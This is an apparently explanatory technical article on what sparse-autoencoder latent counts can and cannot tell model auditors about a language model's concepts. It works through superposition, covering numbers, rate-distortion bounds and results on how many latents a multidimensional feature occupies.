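# What Dictionary Feature Counts Can and Cannot Tell Auditors About a Model's Concepts

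## What is being counted: latents, features and concepts

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network rather than its outputs. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that describes a language model's internal activity as a mixture of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers usually call these items "features" and report how many the list holds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with lists of up to 34 million features. A few months later, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, with more than 30 million features in total.

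Someone auditing a model for its developer or for a regulator reads such figures to learn whether the model represents deception or the production of bioweapons (the Claude list has items for both), and how much of what the model represents anyone has looked at. Whether 34 million is the number of concepts in the model depends on what the researchers counted. The word "feature" has at least three meanings in this literature: a unit of the SAE, a structure inside the model, and an idea that a person might ask about.

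### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single neuron in one small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which involve many neurons at once.

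The linear representation hypothesis is that a meaningful property of the text corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the more strongly the property is present, the further the activation extends in that direction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses grammatical number as an example. If number has a direction, then after a model processes "The keys on the table", a simple linear formula applied to the activation at that point predicts that the subject is plural, and adding a suitable vector to the activation makes "are" more probable relative to "is". The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept is best described this way, and the weak version is that only some are. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and find support for the weak version and substantial evidence that not all representations are linear.

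A layer with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more than *n* features by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this hypothesis in small networks with synthetic data. Levine draws an example with five directions in a plane, pointing from the centre to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active together, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the second. Interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

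In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through an even smaller case, in which two yes-or-no features share a single number. One feature adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second errs only when both are present. If each is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, that happens on one input in ten thousand. A purely linear decoder does much worse, recovering at most half of each feature's variance however rare the features are. So even when everything about the case is known, the number of features one can read out depends on the decoder and on the error one accepts.

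The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so a layer's width does not usefully limit the number of features in it. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that a language model can likely detect "millions or even billions" of features, a range of three orders of magnitude. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, and that SAE-like methods can return interpretable directions where there is no superposition. A long list of interpretable directions is therefore weak evidence that the model had packed that many features into the layer.

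### What an SAE does

An SAE takes in an activation $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few active units. Each unit is a latent, with its own direction in activation space. In the standard form, the SAE and the loss that its training minimises are:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\Big],\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

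The encoder, which consists of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and an offset, gives each latent a score $z_i$, and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its score and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, the reconstructed activation. The first term of the loss penalises the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Experimenters usually hold the decoder directions at unit length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the scores and lengthening the directions to compensate, without setting any more scores to zero.

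The penalty applies to the sum of the scores because a penalty on the number of active latents gives ordinary training no gradient to follow. Penalising the sum also makes scores too small, even when the right latents are active. Later designs use other sparsity rules. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores on each input and discards the rest. JumpReLU, which Lieberum and colleagues used, learns a threshold for each latent, sets scores below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents using approximate gradients.

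These losses reward accurate reconstruction with few active units, and none has a term for meaning. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the recovery of a model's real structure as a separate outcome that needs its own evidence.

Four quantities describe a trained SAE, and the experimenter controls them to different degrees.

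| Quantity | Meaning | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size, or width | The number of latents in the SAE | The experimenter, before training |
| Alive latents | Latents that activate on a stated sample of text (the others are dead) | Training, and the choice of sample |
| L0 | The average number of latents active on one input | The experimenter fairly directly under TopK, and through $\lambda$ under the other rules |
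| Reconstruction error | The gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ | Training, within limits that the width and the sparsity setting impose |

The number in the headlines is normally the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to the same layer of 512 neurons. At one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at seven widths, doubling each time from about 16,000 to about a million. In each study the model stayed the same while the width changed, so the width alone cannot be a finding about the model. Lieberum and colleagues' total of 30 million adds up the latents in more than 400 SAEs at different places in several models, and they note that many of these latents likely overlap.

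The number of alive latents is at least a measurement, but it depends on the sample used. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead by this test. A latent for a subject missing from the sample would also count as dead. The number also depends on what experimenters do to keep latents alive. Gao and colleagues, whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, found that as many as 90% of latents were dead in large dictionaries. They kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

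The three Claude dictionaries had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token (their L0) and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% was missing from the rebuilt versions. Lieberum and colleagues measured both the unexplained variance and how much the model's next-token predictions got worse when they put the rebuilt activations back into it. The unexplained share of variance was roughly comparable across the places they tested, but replacing activations in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, consistently harmed predictions more. An experimenter who names an acceptable error, or tolerance, has to say which of these measures it refers to.

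### Three words for three things

A latent is a part of the SAE. A feature is a structure in the model's own activations, such as a direction, a plane or a curve, which a latent may or may not match. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that a feature should predict that a concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A concept is a category or property that the model can distinguish and use, and it is what an auditor asks about.

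Published papers use these terms less consistently. Templeton and colleagues use "features" both for meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions and for the units of their SAE. Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latents" for the units to keep the two meanings apart. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) does the same, though it uses "features" for the concepts the model operates on. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines a feature in an SAE as the activation of one latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls the hidden variables that sparse coding tries to extract "the concepts". Different papers could therefore describe the same dictionary as having a million latents, features or concepts.

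Calling a latent a feature requires evidence, and Templeton and colleagues asked for two kinds. When the latent is active, the proposed concept should reliably be present in the text, and changing the latent's activity should produce the relevant behaviour. For the first test, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations of each of a few latents. One of these latents responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges and other monuments. They had more trouble measuring how reliably the latent activates when the bridge comes up. Even if a latent passes both tests, other features may serve the same concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, but the model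 may also encode refusal elsewhere.

"Concept" is the least precise of the three words. In much SAE work it means a direction in the model, while in ordinary speech it means a category that people can name. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a "machine concept" as any property whose value some function of the machine determines. Its examples range from whether the machine refuses to answer to a strategy in superhuman chess. This definition allows a third sense of "concept", which is a distinction that the model uses in its behaviour, whether or not anyone has a name for it. The chess strategy is a concept in that sense, but a count of nameable categories would miss it.

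The days of the week show how far the three counts can differ. People name seven days, but Engels and colleagues, whose experiments Shi and colleagues discuss, found that the activations for days form a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so two directions are enough to represent all seven. Overwriting the activation within such planes changed the answers on two templated tasks, which is evidence that the models use this arrangement. The models' behaviour arguably involves one distinction, which day it is, with seven possible values. Seven, two and one are therefore all defensible counts. The count of two could change, because a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, and researchers have not settled which account is right.

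Latents also don't match nameable categories one to one. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it, then examine how closely the sets match. In their illustration, three latents cover the tigers, and one of the three also covers the cars. Combinations of latents can also pick out concepts that no single latent does. If each concept may use one latent or a pair, 1,000 latents supply up to 500,500 distinct labels. This is an upper limit on the number of labels, not evidence that a model has that many concepts. Conversely, a larger dictionary may replace one broad latent with several narrow ones (splitting), or a specific latent may activate in place of a general one on some inputs (absorption). The number of latents is therefore neither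 a lower nor an upper bound on the number of concepts.

Claims that a model represents a feature also vary in strength, and Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. At the lowest level, some procedure that reads the activation predicts the feature's value better than one that does not. At a higher level, changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route. At the highest level, an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

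### Five kinds of audit claim

Auditors can make five kinds of claim about the concepts in a model. A presence claim is that the model represents a particular concept, such as a backdoor in computer code. An absence claim is that it does not represent that concept. A coverage claim is that the audit has found a given share of the model's concepts, overall or within a stated field such as computer security. A comparison claim is that one model, or one version of a model, has more concepts than another. A total claim is that the model has *N* concepts in all, where *N* is the size of its concept inventory, the full set of concepts it represents, if such a set is well defined.

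## Covering numbers and lossy coding: how the allowed error sets the count

Saying that a model has *N* concepts in total assumes that concepts are separate items. But activations can represent things that vary smoothly, such as temperature or a person's age. Anyone counting such things must choose how far apart two activations have to be to count as different, and the total depends on that distance. Covering numbers describe this dependence geometrically, and lossy coding describes it in bits.

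### Balls, packings and bits

Let $K$ be a set of points, such as the activations that a layer produces, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance, a distance. The covering number $N(K,\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that together contain $K$. A line segment of length 1 has covering number 5 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 50 at a tolerance of 0.01. The base-2 logarithm of the covering number is the metric entropy of $K$, which is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one of the balls. Someone who has the list of centres and the label of a ball containing a point can recover that point to within $\varepsilon$.

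The packing number $P(K,\varepsilon)$ is the largest number of points one can pick from $K$ so that every two of them are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. It bounds the covering number from both sides:

$$P(K,2\varepsilon)\;\le\; N(K,\varepsilon)\;\le\; P(K,\varepsilon)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ cannot contain two points more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so each such point needs its own ball. The right-hand inequality holds because, if we pick points of $K$ more than $\varepsilon$ apart until no more will fit, every point of $K$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a picked point, so balls around the picked points cover $K$. The smallest covering is usually hard to find, but a packing gives a lower bound that anyone can check. If an auditor has 500 activations and every pair is more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the covering number is at least 500.

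### Coding with an average error

A covering has to reach every point of $K$, however rarely that point occurs. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function averages over the data instead. It gives the lowest rate, in bits per input, at which a code can keep the mean squared error within $D$:

$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2\le D} I(x;\hat{x})$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the approximate version of $x$, and the mutual information $I(x;\hat{x})$ is the average number of bits that $\hat{x}$ provides about $x$. The minimum runs over every way of assigning approximations to inputs that respects the error limit. For a single Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$, the answer is

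$$R(D)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\qquad\text{for } D\le\sigma^2$$

and zero for larger $D$, since always guessing the mean already achieves an error of $\sigma^2$. Halving the typical error divides $D$ by four and costs one more bit. The rate grows without limit as $D$ approaches zero, so nobody can say how many bits a Gaussian variable contains without naming a tolerance.

With several independent Gaussian directions, the best code assigns no bits to any direction whose variance is at or below a threshold. Suppose one direction has variance 9, another has variance 1, and $D$ is 2, which makes the threshold 1. The larger direction gets about 1.6 bits and the smaller one gets none, so the reconstruction explains 80% of the variance but contains no information about the smaller direction.

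The rate and the covering number are closely related. As Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, prove, data that lie in a closed and bounded set $K$ satisfy

$$R(\varepsilon^2)\le\log_2 N(K,\varepsilon)$$

This is because the ball labels are themselves a code. Their error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every point, so the average squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Buchanan and colleagues need stronger assumptions for a lower bound. If the data are uniform over a union of mutually perpendicular low-dimensional spheres, the rate falls short of the metric entropy by at most a constant times the dimension of the surrounding space. That gap does not grow as the tolerance shrinks, but it could be thousands of bits in a layer with thousands of dimensions. *Information without rolling dice* (2015) describes a similar correspondence for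 signals, where the number of bits grows in proportion to the signal's degrees of freedom but only logarithmically with the ratio of signal size to error.

The two measures can differ widely when some items are rare. Take 1,024 well-separated points, one of which accounts for 99% of the data while the others share the remaining 1% equally. At a small tolerance, the covering number is 1,024, or 10 bits. The rate is at most 0.18 bits, because the common point is nearly always the right guess. The rate is an average, so the rare points barely affect it, but those are the points that matter to an auditor looking for a rare and dangerous concept.

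### One circle, three counts

The circular arrangement that researchers have found for the days of the week makes a good test case, because a circle is simple enough to work out in full. Take the points of a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and suppose that only one latent of an SAE may be active on each point, with a non-negative score. If the angle between a point and the latent's direction is $\theta$, the best score is $\cos\theta$ and the remaining error is $\sin\theta$. Each latent can therefore serve the points up to $\arcsin\varepsilon$ on either side of it, and the whole circle needs

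$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\pi}{\arcsin\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

latents, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 32 latents at an error of 0.1 and 315 at an error of 0.01. These are also the covering numbers of the circle, since each latent does the work of one ball.

If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing right, up, left and down reconstruct every point exactly, because each point is a non-negative mixture of the two directions on either side of it. Three directions 120 degrees apart would also work. An experimenter could therefore count the same circle, which is one feature, as 4, 32 or 315 latents. If only one latent were active but scores could be negative, each latent would cover two opposite arcs, and 16 latents would be enough at an error of 0.1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses that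 signed convention in a covering theorem for features of higher dimension.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls it "tiling" when many latents each respond to a small part of a curve, and "capture" when a small group of latents spans the whole space that the curve occupies. At an error of 0.1, both can convey the same information about a point on the circle. With 32 latents, the identity of the active latent supplies all five bits. With four, the active pair identifies only the quadrant, which is two bits, and the scores have to supply the other three, which a count of latents leaves out.

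### Separate points and continuous sets

For some sets, the count stops changing once the tolerance is small enough. If $K$ consists of $M$ separate points and $\varepsilon$ is less than half the smallest distance between them, no ball can contain two points, so the covering number stays at $M$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks further. For a smooth curve, the covering number keeps growing in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, and for a smooth set of dimension $m$ it grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^m$. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle are therefore hard to distinguish from the whole circle unless the tolerance is fine.

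| Tolerance | Balls for seven points on the unit circle | Balls for the whole circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 315 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 3,142 |

This suggests testing whether a set has a natural count by shrinking the tolerance and checking whether the covering number levels off. Real activations complicate this test in two ways.

One is noise, because a word's activation changes with its context. Each day of the week therefore occupies a cloud rather than a point. The number of balls can then level off only when the tolerance is larger than the clouds and smaller than the gaps between them. Below that range, the number starts to rise again. Buchanan and colleagues give a related example with 358 noisy samples from two lines and a plane. At each tolerance, they chose the grouping with the lowest coding rate. When the tolerance was near the noise level, the best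 grouping had the correct three clusters. A very large tolerance merged all the samples into one cluster, and a very small one put each sample in its own cluster. The jumps between these regimes were sharp, though Buchanan and colleagues know of no rigorous theory that explains them.

The other complication is that a sample's covering number always levels off at or below the sample size. A plateau at 10,000 in a sample of 10,000 activations is therefore not evidence of 10,000 separate items. To count as evidence, the plateau has to stay at the same value when the sample grows.

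It isn't obvious what the test would find for the days of the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports an experiment in which the researchers moved activations in steps from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. So the model can respond sensibly to the points in between. But the covering number depends on where activations occur, and the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary text ever produces activations at those points.

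### Combinations outnumber concepts

Even a clean plateau can be the wrong number. A single activation usually represents several things at once, so a covering of all activations counts combinations of concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work with a simple model in which each concept is either on or off and the activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are on. Suppose there are 1,000 such concepts, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and exactly 10 are on at a time. The number of possible patterns is

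$$\binom{1000}{10}\approx 2.6\times10^{23}$$

Any two of these patterns are at least $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the covering number is $2.6\times10^{23}$ at every tolerance below about 0.7, with a logarithm of about 78 bits. This count passes the plateau test, yet it is more than $10^{20}$ times the number of concepts. Real text would produce far fewer patterns, since concepts occur together in regular ways, but the covering number would still be a count of patterns rather than concepts.

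An auditor also can't work backwards from the 78 bits to the 1,000 concepts, because a layer with 133 concepts, 20 of them on at a time, also has about 78 bits' worth of patterns. Doubling the inventory from 1,000 to 2,000 while 10 remain on adds only 10 bits, whereas keeping 1,000 concepts and having 20 on adds 60. The number of bits depends mostly on how many concepts are on in each activation. Getting from patterns to concepts requires splitting each activation into parts, and the geometry of the covering doesn't determine how to split it. SAEs use sparsity as the rule, which is an assumption about the model.

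### What 65% explained variance means as a tolerance

SAE papers usually report explained variance rather than a distance. The conversion is short. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the unexplained fraction of the variance as

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The square root of this fraction is the typical error divided by the typical distance of an activation from the mean, or the spread of the data. At 65%, the minimum for the Claude dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the unexplained fraction is 0.35 and the typical error is about 0.59 of the spread. The unit circle, whose spread is 1, gives an idea of how coarse that is.

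| Variance explained | Typical error, as a share of the spread | Latents that keep every point of the circle within that error, one active at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.59 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 32 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 315 |

The last column is stricter than explained variance, which only constrains the average error. Three evenly spaced latents explain 71% of the circle's variance, although their error on some points is 0.87. Rare features also have little effect on the average. If a feature is present on one token in ten thousand and moves the activation by about the spread of the data, an SAE that omits it loses about 0.01% of the variance.

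A single dominant direction can also distort the figure, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separately tracks the share of variance along the leading direction. If that direction holds 60% of the variance, an SAE could explain 65% of the total by reconstructing it perfectly and explaining only an eighth of the rest. The error would be 0.94 relative to the spread in the remaining directions, so the SAE would miss almost everything outside the leading one. Two dictionaries with the same explained variance may therefore have quite different tolerances for the concepts an auditor is asking about.

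### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

The superposition hypothesis involves a tolerance of its own. If features have nearly perpendicular directions, the number that fit in a layer depends on how much overlap counts as "nearly". Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap allowed, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between two directions. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) estimates how many directions one can draw at random in $d$ dimensions before some pair is likely to exceed the limit. The number is about

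$$e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

times a factor that depends on the probability of success one asks for. The factor is 1 when that probability is about 37%, and any probability above zero is enough to show that such a set of directions exists.

Several language models with about 7 billion parameters have layers of 4,096 dimensions. For that width, the formula gives about 28,000 directions at an overlap of 0.1 and about $6\times10^{17}$ at 0.2, more than 20 trillion times as many. At an overlap of 0.05 it gives only 13, which is useless as an estimate because a space of 4,096 dimensions always has 4,096 perpendicular directions.

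Random drawing can reach these numbers, and the true maximum is higher by an unknown amount. Finding that maximum is a problem of packing points on a sphere, which mathematicians have not solved for such dimensions, as Luisto (2025) explains in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*. An upper limit based on surface area is about $6.6\times10^{711}$ for 4,096 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1. Luisto considers such limits quite useless in practice, because the same method would allow more than $10^{618}$ exactly perpendicular directions when the true maximum is 4,096. In 768 dimensions, between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions seem achievable at an overlap of 0.1, while the area-based limit is about $10^{134}$.

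How much overlap a model can tolerate depends on how many features are active at once and how accurately later layers must read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study the case in which a linear formula must recover every one of $m$ features to within $\varepsilon$ whenever at most $k$ are active. If any two features overlap by at most $\mu$, each active feature can disturb the reading of another by up to $\mu$, so an overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ is safe. They prove that a number of dimensions $d$ proportional to $k^2\log m$ is enough for a fixed $\varepsilon$, and that nearly that many are necessary. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with $d/k^2$, and doubling $k$ cuts the exponent to about a quarter. Non-linear decoding needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions.

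This guarantee covers the worst case, and the interference is usually smaller. With ten features active at full strength and overlaps of up to 0.1, the other nine could together shift a reading by 0.9. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is only 1/64 and the disturbances partly cancel, so the usual shift is about 0.05. Garg and colleagues also show that the direction used to read a feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions that represent the other features, but the representing directions need not be nearly perpendicular to one another. The number of nearly perpendicular directions is therefore a rough measure of capacity rather than a strict limit on the number of readable features, and it is the same for a trained layer as for an untrained one of the same width.

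### Ideal codes and trained dictionaries

Covering numbers and rates describe the best possible codes, whereas an SAE is a restricted code that training may not fully optimise. Shannon's rates apply to codes that encode long blocks of data together. *Efficient sphere-covering and converse measure concentration via generalized coding theorems* studies the corresponding geometric problem of covering almost all of the long blocks with balls, where codes approach the optimum only as the blocks get longer. An SAE encodes each activation separately, with a single-layer encoder.

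Its training loss also differs from reconstruction error alone. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on the points of a circle, with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the sum of the scores. Four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly, but the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose, and it levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of them. The penalty can explain this, because exact reconstruction needs scores that add up to 1.27 on average with four latents, but only 1.01 with 24 evenly spaced ones. When Michaud and colleagues also let the points' distance from the centre vary, the SAEs did not tile the shape, and the loss levelled off early. In their analysis, an on-or-off feature takes one latent, and a second brings no improvement. The number of latents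 a feature takes up thus depends on the penalty and the feature's exact shape, as well as on the tolerance.

Rate and dictionary size are also different quantities. Mencattini and colleagues describe an SAE as a link between a sender and a receiver who both have the dictionary in advance. The sender transmits only the scores, and the rate is the average number of active latents, which does not include the size of the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) likewise distinguishes the total number of features from the number needed to describe one input, and studies the trade-off between them.

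The number of bits needed to identify a token's active latents grows slowly with the size of the dictionary. If 300 latents are active, identifying them, without their scores, takes at most about 3,900 bits in a dictionary of a million latents and about 5,500 bits in a dictionary of 34 million. The larger dictionary has 34 times as many latents but needs about 1.4 times as many bits.

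## How many latents one many-dimensional concept takes

With non-negative scores, reconstructing a circle to an error of 0.1 takes 32 latents if only one may be active at a time, but three latents reconstruct it exactly if two may be active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this contrast for features that fill more dimensions, giving a minimum number of latents for an idealised feature. The evidence on how trained SAEs represent such features is mixed.

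### A covering number for sparse codes

Suppose a feature lies in a $d$-dimensional subspace of the layer, and consider the activations it can produce at one strength $t$, meaning at distance $t$ from the origin. The $k$-sparse covering number $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of directions for which every such activation is within $\varepsilon$ of a mixture of at most $k$ of the directions. For $k=1$, it is the smallest number of lines through the origin that pass within $\varepsilon$ of every point. If $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ is greater than $k$, different inputs have to use different sets of latents, and Dalili and Mahdavi count the feature as split.

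Their theorem is that, for $k$ below $d$ and a small enough error,

$$L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)\;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere the feature covers, but not on the error. The growth stops once $k$ reaches $d$, because $d$ perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions, and the points of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of it form a band. The band is thin in each of the $d-k$ remaining dimensions, so its area shrinks in proportion to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ directions from a dictionary of $N$, and the bands for these choices must cover the feature. So $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$, and taking the $k$th root gives the exponent in the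 theorem.

For $d=3$, the exponent is 2 when one latent may be active and 1/2 when two may be. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore multiplies the bound by 100 with one latent and by about 3.2 with two. If the feature covers the whole sphere, the areas are simple enough to calculate, so actual numbers can replace the unknown constant. A share $1-\sqrt{1-(\varepsilon/t)^2}$ of the sphere lies within $\varepsilon$ of a single line, and a share $\varepsilon/t$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the plane through two directions.

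| Error, as a share of the strength | One latent active | Two active | Three active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 200 | at least 5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | at least 20,000 | at least 15 | 3 |
| 0.001 | at least 2,000,000 | at least 46 | 3 |

The theorem allows negative scores, but most SAEs allow only non-negative ones, so they need at least $d+1$ latents to reconstruct a full sphere exactly, or $2d$ if the latents come in opposite pairs.

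The theorem also assumes that the feature includes every direction within some angle of a central one. A thin curve doesn't meet this condition. A helix, for example, spans three dimensions, but with one latent active its count grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as for any smooth curve, rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$. Predicting the count therefore requires knowing both the dimension of the subspace and how much of it the feature fills.

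### When the limit on active latents matters

Experimenters limit the total number of active latents, not the number per feature. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents can use two for a ring and three for a sphere, and then the theorem does not imply that either feature will split. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that their bound requires a limit per feature that is smaller than the feature's dimension.

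They also extend the bound to activations that contain several features, but only for codes that use at most $k$ latents for the whole activation, with $k$ still below the dimension of one feature. The extended bound replaces $\varepsilon$ with an effective error of $\varepsilon+\eta+\mu st$, where $\eta$ is the largest noise, $\mu$ is the largest overlap between features' subspaces and $s$ is the largest number of features active at once. If four features are active and $\mu$ is 0.05, the effective error is at least a fifth of the feature's strength, so the bound cannot exceed $C\cdot 5^{(d-k)/k}$, however accurate the SAE becomes.

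They also used synthetic data to test what happens when an SAE has too few latents in total. They combined four features at a time from a set of 256, each with 1 to 16 dimensions, and trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on these combinations. For each feature, they counted the latents that supplied 90% of the SAE's output within that feature's subspace.

| Latents active per input | $d=1$ | $d=4$ | $d=8$ | $d=12$ | $d=16$ |
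|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

The count is close to $2d$ everywhere except in the last cell. With 32 latents for four features, the average is eight per feature, half of what a 16-dimensional feature needs. The SAE used twenty times as many latents (647) but reconstructed the features much worse, with the variance explained within their subspaces falling from 92.6% to 47.1%.

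### What an L1 penalty rewards

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result concerns the training loss. The standard SAE uses an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the scores. Even if an SAE already has $d$ perpendicular latents that span the feature, extra latents reduce this sum, as with the circle. For example, a point of strength $t$ halfway between two of the perpendicular latents needs scores that add up to $1.41t$, but a latent pointing straight at it needs a score of only $t$.

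The proof uses a loss equal to half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the scores. With this loss, the best score on each perpendicular latent is too small by $\lambda$, which leaves an error of $\lambda$ along each of the $d$ directions. Adding a latent that points equally along all of them lowers the loss whenever $d$ is at least 2, because raising its score from zero reduces the error term at a rate of $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ and increases the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. Dalili and Mahdavi show that any other new direction in the subspace also lowers the average loss, provided that $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt{d}$. They also consider an SAE whose spare latents duplicate the perpendicular ones. Turning one duplicate slightly towards the other directions lowers the loss, so this unsplit dictionary is not a local minimum.

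This result assumes the best possible scores for each input, whereas an SAE's encoder computes scores in a single step. It covers only one feature, spread evenly over a sphere at a single strength. It does not show how many extra latents training would add, or compare their benefit with that of using the same latents for other features. It has no counterpart for TopK, which does not penalize the size of the scores.

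A feature can also split across many latents without having many dimensions. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which a two-valued attribute concerning the position of a name in a sentence took at least ten latents. The latents were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident meaning. In a constructed example from the same work, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. So an auditor who finds ten latents for one attribute can't infer that the attribute has ten values or ten dimensions.

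### Features that vary in strength

A feature's strength can vary between a language model's activations, and Michaud and colleagues found in small experiments that such variation greatly affects how many latents keep reducing an SAE's loss. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from hollow spheres, which all have the same strength, and on points from thick shells, whose strengths range from 0.5 to 2. On the higher-dimensional hollow spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. On the shells, it levelled off at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, probably because the SAE used one latent for each perpendicular direction and one for its opposite. The loss of JumpReLU SAEs also levelled off at about $2d$ on the shells. If features in language models are like the shells, a three-dimensional one should take about six latents, however large the dictionary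 is.

This is hard to reconcile with the L1 result. A point halfway between two latents needs scores that total 1.41 times its strength, so the argument for extra latents applies at every strength. With the best possible scores, extra latents would therefore lower the loss on the shells too.

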